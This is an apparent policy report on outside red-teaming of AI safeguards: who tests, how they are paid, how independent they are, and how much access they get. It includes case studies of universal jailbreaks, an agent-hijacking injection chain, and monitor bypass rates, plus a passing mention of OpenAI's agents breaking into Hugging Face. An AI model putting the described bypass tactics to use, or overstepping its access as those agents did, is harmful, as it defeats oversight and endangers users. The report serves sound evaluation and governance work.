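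This matters even more for Gray Swan's relaunch. On 20 October 2026 the company opened a redesigned arena with its largest prize pool yet, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The competition ran for three weeks, was due to add new scenarios each week until 2 November, and covered only indirect prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the targets were the agent systems companies use in their products, and that Reflection had entered its own model, Beam, and helped fund the prizes. The setting is more realistic than in 2025, but the person at risk is usually the agent's user, so the results cannot establish whether safeguards stop malicious users.

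### Unrequested tests, and Microsoft's alliance

Researchers who test a released model on their own initiative choose their own targets, and their universities or funders pay for the work. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on freely available models and found that many also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT. No developer had commissioned the study. Three of the four researchers, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, now work at Gray Swan, which developers pay to do similar testing.

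Independent researchers can follow an idea for months and publish results that embarrass a company. If they use ordinary accounts, they also face the same safeguards as an attacker, including account bans. But those bans can lock them out, they usually start testing after release, and they cannot see which safeguard stopped them. They have more reason to publish a clever new attack than a long list of failed ones, so it is hard to judge from published research how often safeguards stop attacks.

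Comparisons between companies can help with this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four models under the same conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. FAR.AI describes the ranking as independent.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which has two separate parts. In the first, meant to strengthen independent research, Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, according to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. In the second, it is building a network of specialists who will take part directly in red teaming where its own staff lack a language, regional knowledge or technical expertise.

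The gifts are fairly small. NYU (2026) reported receiving $25,000 for its Alignment Research Group, and Pistorius (2026) gave the same figure for a laboratory at the University of Washington. If all 18 received that amount, Microsoft spent $450,000. The money carries no conditions, so the researchers need not attack a Microsoft product. NYU's group will use its gift for research on the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. A university's membership of the alliance is therefore no evidence that it has tested Microsoft's safeguards. The specialist network is more relevant, but the announcement gave no results from it.

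### Breadth, depth and vetting

A crowd is useful mainly because its members think differently. The best competitor on Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company hiring security engineers would probably have overlooked. If 2,000 people each try their first few ideas, they will test a far wider range of attacks than a team of five. A crowd can also show how widely an attack applies. In the 2025 challenge, techniques that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, which is easier to see when many people attack many models at once.

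The same arrangement discourages depth. A competitor who can win money by reusing one technique on a dozen easy targets has little reason to spend three weeks on a hard one. Crowds also spread their effort unevenly. In 2025 OpenAI's o3, which was added late, received about 14,000 chats, while one version of Claude received nearly 119,000. A small expert team can spend its whole budget on a single product, learn how its layers of safeguards interact and build on partial successes.

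Even when a competition attracts many entrants, few of them may be doing the difficult work. Of the 4,508 people who took part in Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, only 1,179 achieved a break. Its earlier contest on indirect prompt injection attracted 464 participants, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the strongest models. Early contestants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, although he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

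Testers are even harder to find for dangerous subjects. Someone testing safeguards against biological weapons has to know enough biology to recognise a harmful answer, and enough about jailbreaking to get one. The developer must also trust that person with the results, since a successful test may produce dangerous information and a working method for getting more of it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access rules for this reason, and add that testers need more knowledge to judge the answers as models improve. Each condition is sensible, but few people meet all of them, and fewer still are free in the weeks before a launch. Those who qualify are also likely to come from similar institutions, which reduces the variety that makes outside testers useful.

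One way to find testers is to recruit widely on harmless tasks and then select the best performers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes an exercise run with NIST that any adult living in the United States could join. Its 457 participants tried, among other things, to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. A developer could use the same approach to find talented jailbreakers it would otherwise never have met, check their backgrounds and pair them with biologists. It would still have to test the real safeguards afterwards, because requests for spoilers would not test a classifier trained to detect weapons questions.

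### Matching testers to the question

Most commissioners will need more than one arrangement. If the budget allows only one, the table gives a starting point for common questions.

| Question | Suitable testers | Who selects and pays them | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a skilled attacker with several weeks get serious help? | Government institute or contracted specialists, with subject experts to check answers | The institute itself, or the developer | Unusual approaches that a small team does not think of |
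| Do the safeguards block a fixed list of dangerous tasks before launch? | Contracted firm | The developer | Anything outside the contract |
| Would the answers that get through help someone cause harm? | Invited subject experts | Usually the developer | Bypasses that need jailbreaking skill |
| Is there a kind of attack the developer has not considered? | Open competition or public bounty | Participants select themselves; sponsors or the developer pay for successes | Hard targets that need long, patient work |
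| Do the safeguards work in other languages and regions? | Local specialists, such as those Microsoft is recruiting | The developer | Attacks outside the specialists' language or field |
| Do the safeguards still hold months after release? | Continuing bounty, plus researchers working on their own initiative | The developer pays the bounty; researchers find their own funding | Areas that nobody happens to choose |
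| Are one company's safeguards stronger than another's? | Government institute or independent researchers using the same method on each | The institute or the researchers' funders | Safeguards that only some customers have |

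## Payment, scope and publication: what keeps testers independent

In most of these arrangements the developer chooses the testers, pays them, or both. It usually also decides what they attack, how long they have, what they can see and what they may publish. These contract terms matter almost as much as the testers' skill, because any of them can make safeguards look stronger than they are, even if everyone involved is honest, and readers may not be able to tell from the published result.

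Much of the best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its assessments mostly cover what agents might do on their own rather than how criminals might misuse a chatbot, but METR deals with the same companies and has been unusually frank about the terms they set.

### Choosing and paying the tester

A developer can hire a firm that it expects to be lenient, and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be. Even if the published account has no errors, a sceptical reader would notice that the system card names the testers but not their fee, that the same firms return launch after launch, and that their findings appear only in the developer's words. OpenAI's account of the four organisations that tested Astra has several of these features. They prove nothing about the quality of the work, but they make it hard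 to rule out leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work.

Testers have very different policies on money. METR takes none from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies, and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It accepts a lot of free model use from the companies it assesses, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and labels each as either a partnership or done with no company involvement. Any tester could easily disclose the same information.

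Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks clients for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favour a client, but Apollo still depends on clients who could hire somebody else.

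Donations also raise questions about independence. The Decoder reported that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking. The reported funders included the AI Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain if audits become common, and industry insiders. METR's rules would exclude some donors of that kind.

Government institutes do not need a developer's fee, but a company that dislikes an institute's findings can withhold its next model. Institutes may also rely on private firms. Under an agreement with the US institute, Scale AI, a commercial company, presented itself as the institute's first independent model evaluator. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities. The agreement is some evidence of Scale's competence, but Scale still has a commercial interest because it invites model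 builders to use its tests.

A firm that sells defences as well as tests has a conflict of interest, even if it is paid a flat fee. If the developer already uses the firm's filter, the firm is testing its own product and has a reason to report fewer flaws. If not, it has a reason to report more, because every jailbreak it finds helps to advertise the filter. Readers therefore need to know which case applies. A contract can require the firm to publish a list of what it sells to the developer, and can assign the testing of those products to someone else.

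Tech Policy Press published a proposal to stop frontier AI companies from paying their own assessors directly. The companies would instead pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Unless outsiders ran the fund, though, the companies would still control the money jointly, and they may all prefer mild findings.

### Setting the tasks and the clock

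When a developer writes the task list, the results can be accurate but answer only a narrow question. The usual sign is a result given as a share of the tasks on a fixed list, with no findings outside the list and no mention of who wrote it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria, and change the scope when they find something unexpected. A contract can guarantee this freedom and require the report to separate the tasks the developer requested from those the testers added.

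Even testers who choose their own tasks may reveal their methods as they work. A developer that sees every prompt could block those prompts before the test ends, and the final result would then be poor evidence of how the safeguards handle new attacks. In a pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and for tests by government bodies. In a safeguard test, the developer eventually needs the successful attacks to fix the weaknesses, but the contract can let testers withhold them until they have finished.

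A test that is too short leaves questions open, and honest testers list them in their report. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could resolve questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. The work took six days, and the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for the extra four.

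Charnock and colleagues suggest that, instead of ending on a fixed date, a test could continue until the testers have completed a specified set of tests or can answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. A maximum length would limit the developer's commitment. They warn that a developer free to choose when tests happen may commission them when it expects good results. A contract can prevent this by setting regular dates or naming events that trigger a new test. For safeguards, an obvious trigger would be replacing a classifier.

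### Withholding access

Testers cannot report on parts of a system they cannot see. METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They described their access limits in their report, so readers can take them into account. If a report does not describe the testers' access, readers cannot tell whether the testers examined a component and found nothing or never saw it.

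Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work. The developer should also grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessor that reason. A commissioner could go further and let the testers publish a list of refusals.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has welcomed draft EU rules that would put some of this into law. The rules specify what the European Commission could demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's employees have. But a private red team could not invoke these powers on its own.

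### Editing the report

Readers are unlikely to notice when a developer has edited a report, because a deleted finding may leave no trace. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

Approval rights do not always change a report much. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. His account is reassuring about the GPT-5 report, but he gave it in a reply on an online forum, where many of the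 report's readers will not have seen it.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. However, any company could leave the study silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

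The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms. A company has most reason to leave when the findings are bad, so published assessments will tend to be more favorable. Readers also can't tell whether a report names every company that started. METR's better terms did not become its normal ones. Its study of the four companies covered a period that ended in March 2026, and in June OpenAI again had the right to approve METR's text.

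Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a limited time to correct facts and a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" needs a tight definition, since almost any serious jailbreak hurts the developer's business. If a developer insists on an exit clause, the contract can at least require the tester to publish the purpose and dates of the work.

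### The next contract

The prospect of future work can influence even a tester that charges nothing. METR writes that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its four-company study and smaller decisions during it. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

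METR stands by its conclusions, and few other testers have published anything as candid. Its account shows that refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because METR also needs the companies to give it their next models. A commenter on METR's post argued that an evaluator has more to lose than the company if they stop working together.

Testers under this pressure might publish a tactful report that describes weaknesses without saying which company had them, or that avoids ranking the products they compared. An agreement that covers several releases, and that the developer cannot cancel because of a finding, would reduce the pressure. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they can join the developer or one of its competitors. US law already requires some senior bank examiners to wait a year before taking paid work with institutions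 they examined. Rotation and waiting periods are difficult in a field with so few qualified people, so Charnock and colleagues expect disclosing and managing conflicts of interest to be especially important.

### Audits, embedded assessors and a standard for evaluators

Three recent proposals would turn terms like these into common practice. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. Misuse by customers is one of the four kinds of risk it covers. It grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

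- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

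An ordinary outside test of one product's safeguards would probably reach AAL-1 at most. The proposal also calls for an accreditation programme for auditors and an oversight body that could revoke their accreditation. It recommends that each audit state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

The proposal's lead author, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI. AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, which the state's governor signed in July 2026. According to MINT Research, from 2028 the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The law is a step towards mandatory outside scrutiny, but the auditors will check compliance with the statute, including the duty to publish a safety framework, so a company could pass without anyone attempting a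 jailbreak.

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would work inside a developer's offices with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. They would be there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

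Companies have begun to adopt the idea. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its systems for monitoring AI agents, and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI followed. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The value of these public promises depends on the contracts that follow. The proposal focuses on how companies control their own AI systems, so an embedded team might never test the safeguards that customers face. A commissioner of a safeguard test can still use the proposal's terms on access, conflicts of interest and publication.

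The third proposal comes from evaluators themselves: *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's invitation to the forum's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to AEF-1, describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists version 1, updated in December 2025, in its bibliography.

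In 2026 the forum also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. Charnock and colleagues, citing the forum, write that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome. Developers may not accept the conditions that evaluators agree on. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was not an embedded assessment, but it would have failed the condition on editorial control because OpenAI had to approve the text.

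Developers describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments may, "in appropriate contexts", help to confirm safety claims and add expertise. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". All of this wording leaves the decision with the developer.

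### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who test a public product on their own initiative avoid most of these pressures, because the developer neither pays them nor edits their work. But they have no agreement that authorises the test. A company's terms of service typically forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the company can close a researcher's account for doing what a paid tester does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

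US law is unclear on whether researchers may attack a safeguard without the company's permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises access to a computer without authorisation, and a researcher with a paid account has permission to use the service but not to attack it. The Supreme Court read part of the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which probably helps such researchers, but that case concerned a police officer's misuse of a database. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a safeguard is such a measure. Even a weak legal claim can deter a researcher who cannot afford a lawyer.

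Image models pose a more serious danger to testers, who might accidentally produce sexual images of children. Possessing such images can be a crime whatever the researcher's purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the twelve flaw-reporting systems they surveyed gave guidance on this material.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and others proposed a legal "safe harbour" to protect good-faith researchers from legal reprisals and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions. There is a precedent in software security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it.

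Researchers whom a company exempts from bans under the technical safe harbour cannot test those bans. The company could avoid this problem by letting its systems ban researchers as usual and then restoring their accounts quickly on appeal.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. Developers do offer ways to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey includes an Anthropic channel on the bounty platform HackerOne, an OpenAI channel on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, and Google's own programme. A bounty usually authorises testing that stays within its rules, but those rules may exclude the jailbreaks a researcher wants to study. Google's programme, for example, accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines,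 and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Only three of the twelve reporting systems, including Anthropic's, allowed anonymous reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours that apply only to people who follow established good practice. Safe harbours need some condition like this, because otherwise a criminal caught extracting weapons advice could claim to be a researcher. Contracted testers can get protection more easily by writing it into their agreement, along with the limits of what they may do. Charnock and colleagues recommend this and say the agreement should also preserve testers' whistleblowing rights.

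### What developers can fairly ask for

Working closely with a developer can threaten testers' independence, but it can also make their tests better. While working at Anthropic, METR's evaluator found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that METR described as "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of its infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one of the bugs in less than 24 hours. A red team attacking safeguards against misuse would probably also benefit from talking to the people who built them.

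Developers also have secrets to protect. Testers on site may overhear conversations outside the scope of their work or learn how engineers approach problems, both of which a competitor would value. Remote testers need credentials that somebody could steal. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, maps the security risks of outside access and the controls that could reduce them, and discloses that Google supported the project. Testers can do much to reduce these risks themselves. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

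A developer may also reasonably fear that a red team's candid report will become evidence against it. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to notify the developer of any legal demand for their findings, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential.

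Finally, a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends maximum transparency by default. Apollo Research starts every project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a justification for lowering it. Safeguard testers can reconcile the two approaches by withholding the prompts and harmful answers but publishing how many jailbreaks they found, how much work each one took, how serious it was and under what terms they tested. Attackers can't learn how to repeat jailbreaks from the number found, so a developer that wants to remove that number needs some other justification.

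### Whether depth costs independence

A tester with only an ordinary account can publish freely but sees little of the system. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a version of the model without guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. These cases suggest that testers give up some independence to get more access.

METR's study of four companies is evidence that testers can get more access without giving up independence. METR says the study involved more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. Similarly, the AI Security Institute had the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards before release and still chose its own targets.

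The conflict seems to come mainly from the developer's power to withdraw access. Inspectors in other industries often have deep access that does not depend on staying on good terms with the companies they inspect. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently inside the largest banks.

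*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a system in which evaluators could analyse a model's internal computations without seeing its raw parameters, with controls on what information leaves the system. If it worked, developers would have less reason to fear that testers might leak trade secrets, and a weaker case for requiring approval of what testers publish.

Part of the conflict would remain even then. Testers who stay long enough to understand a system also get to know the people who built it, and may start to share their view of which flaws matter. Rotating testers reduces this risk but loses their knowledge of the system. Charnock and colleagues' other suggestion, periodic review by off-site colleagues, keeps that knowledge and needs fewer people. In a red-team test of only a few weeks, testers have less time to become attached to their hosts. The commissioner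 can then usually give them deep access without much loss of independence, if the contract already says who controls the published text.

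## How much access to give the testers

The commissioner of a test has to decide what the testers may see and change. The testers could attack the product from an ordinary account, as a criminal would. The developer could also show them how the safeguards work, switch some safeguards off, or build a special version for them to attack. This extra access helps the testers find weaknesses faster but makes the test less like a real attack.

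### From an ordinary account to a custom build

Testers with ordinary accounts use the product as customers do and can be banned like them, but they can't see which safeguard stopped them. They may spend days rewording a request that already gets past the model's safety training, because they don't know that a classifier is blocking it.

The developer can add to this in several ways, and most serious tests combine a few of them.

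| What the developer provides | What testers can learn | What a real attacker would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account on the released product | Whether an attack works against every safeguard a customer meets | Nothing |
| Exemption from account bans | Whether a working attack exists, however many failed attempts it takes | Freedom to fail repeatedly |
| Internal policies and safeguard designs | Where the rules have gaps and which component to attack | The documents |
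| Classifier scores or a monitor's written reasoning | Which safeguard stopped an attempt, and by how much or why | Feedback on near misses |
| Helpful-only model | How good an answer the model can give when it doesn't refuse | The unrestricted model |
| Switches for individual safeguards | How strong each safeguard is by itself | The chance to attack one at a time |
| Prototypes and custom builds | Whether a planned safeguard or a fix works before customers have it | Early sight of the safeguard |

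*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can send requests and read the outputs. At AL2, they can also retrain the model on their own data, see how its classifiers respond, and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. AL3 gives them full access to the model's internal computations and lets them test the classifiers separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the EU's code of practice requires and AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers. They found that no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3's full model access on a closed commercial model.

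These levels suit capability tests better than safeguard tests. Charnock and colleagues place testing of the released product below AL1, but in a safeguard test only an ordinary account puts testers in an attacker's position. A helpful-only model and the ability to switch off classifiers both count as AL1, although they give a safeguard tester a large advantage over a real attacker.

The labels are also defined inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the RUSI study of access risks, uses the same three levels but puts the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at AL2. Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. A contract should therefore list each item the testers will get instead of citing a level.

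Time limits how much testers can do with their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. A team with one week will get little use out of detailed documentation on safeguard design.

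### The UK institute's work with OpenAI

In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, with far more access than a customer has, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an ongoing collaboration not specific to one launch. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and the August release of GPT-5.

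OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models, which check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so the institute could test parts of the system separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts. The institute's team, which included specialists in AI red teaming and biosecurity, looked for universal jailbreaks.

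The teams worked in rounds, with the institute attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and the institute attacking again. The two teams, including OpenAI's engineers, met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to what the institute found.

According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, the testers began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, using requests that OpenAI had supplied. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the card it had not yet sent the updated system back for testing.

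Over the period, the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. OpenAI found the tests of the complete product especially useful because they revealed configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the monitor alone would probably have missed these gaps, since the material never reached it.

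According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak that got past every layer took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned.

That is a prediction, since bans were off during the institute's tests, but OpenAI has some separate evidence for it. During other red teaming of ChatGPT Agent, the company ran two days of the testers' traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This suggests the process can catch people who probe heavily for dangerous biology. OpenAI does not report how much the testers had extracted before the bans, or whether the process would catch someone who worked slowly across several accounts.

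Most of what the public knows about this work comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the US centre worked with both companies in partnership with the UK institute, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

### The US centre's test, and Anthropic's account

CAISI, the US centre, also tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, but its aim was to find out whether an outsider could make the agent act against its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the product was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

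CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Its testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but they later found a way to combine the two vulnerabilities with another kind of attack. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

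Testers need time to follow up what they find. In this test, a team that had stopped at its first analysis would have reported two harmless bugs. The test provides no evidence about safeguards against malicious users.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, says that the company gave both bodies several early versions of its constitutional classifiers and continued to share newer ones. It also supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only models also helped them score harmful answers precisely.

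The two companies' arrangements were similar, but the testers got different feedback. OpenAI let the UK institute read its monitors' reasoning, which can explain why a monitor flagged something. Anthropic showed both bodies its classifiers' scores during testing, so they could tell whether a change to an attack brought it closer to succeeding. Anthropic also gave them a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its policy prohibits, and was in contact with them daily at critical times.

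One universal jailbreak from this work led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that single technique. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities found or hours worked, and it doesn't mention account bans, so readers can't tell from the two posts which company's safeguards were harder to bypass.

### Reading results from deep access

Suppose a team that can see classifier scores and is exempt from account bans finds a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. A criminal of equal skill with an ordinary account would have to guess why each attempt failed, and might lose the account on the first day. The team's 40 hours are therefore not an estimate of how long the criminal would need.

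OpenAI says that in its own test the institute had "resources and conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to", and that malicious users would find it much harder to encounter some of the failures the institute found. The argument is sound, but it is also convenient for developers, who could use it to play down almost anything a well-equipped team finds.

The risk of a ban deters people least when they can reuse someone else's jailbreak. The failed attempts that raise flags mostly happen while someone is developing a jailbreak. If that person shares it, the next user can skip those attempts and may raise few flags.

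Greater access makes a team's failure easier to interpret. If skilled testers have the design documents, live scores and no fear of bans, and still find nothing after several weeks, an equally skilled outsider with the same time would probably fail too. Failure by testers using an ordinary account is weaker evidence, because they may have been close to success without knowing it.

A commissioner who can pay for two rounds should give the first team deep access, fix what it finds, and then have different people attack the final version from ordinary accounts, with account bans enforced. The second team should not see the first team's notes, because replaying a known jailbreak from an ordinary account shows whether it still works there, but not how hard it would be for a stranger to discover. In both rounds, the testers should record which kinds of access each finding depended on. The hours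 the second team spends finding a jailbreak still need adjusting for skill and money before they can be used to estimate how long a particular attacker would take.

### One layer or the whole product

With deep access, testers can attack one safeguard at a time, which can produce very different results from attacking the whole product. OpenAI tested the layers of ChatGPT Agent separately. On difficult requests written by red teamers with relevant PhDs, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. On a different set of hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it was meant to catch.

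The model failed on 12.1% of its cases and the monitor missed 16.2% of its own. Multiplying these rates gives about 2%, which estimates how often both would fail only if the two test sets are comparable and a request that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. The second assumption may not hold, because attackers deliberately look for requests that get past both.

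OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, reports that the UK institute found multiple jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. A test of the model alone would have recorded several serious failures, while a test that counted only what got past every layer would have left most of them out.

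If testers report only whether they defeated a product's safeguards, the developer may not notice that those safeguards depend mostly on one layer. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let it bypass some layers but not all. It considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. However, the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring was a potential single point of failure.

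OpenAI sometimes estimates how the whole system would perform by checking finished attacks against its monitor. For GPT-5, it hired 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks through the API. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for bioweapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. On Gray Swan's arena, 28,367 attempts produced 277 jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

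These checks are quick and useful, but they test the monitor against attacks that are already written. If the monitor blocked a tester during an attack, the tester could change the attack and try again. In 80 hours of attacking GPT-5 through the API, FAR.AI found one potential way past the whole monitoring system, although the quality of the answers fell substantially.

Developers still need tests of single layers, because these take less work to repeat and make faults easier to locate. OpenAI reused ChatGPT Agent's monitoring models for GPT-5 without repeating the tests of those components. That saved work, but the combination needed its own test because a new model may phrase a dangerous answer in a way the old monitor handles badly. Only a test of the complete product can find routes that bypass the monitor, like the ones the UK institute discovered.

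### Leaks, theft and misuse

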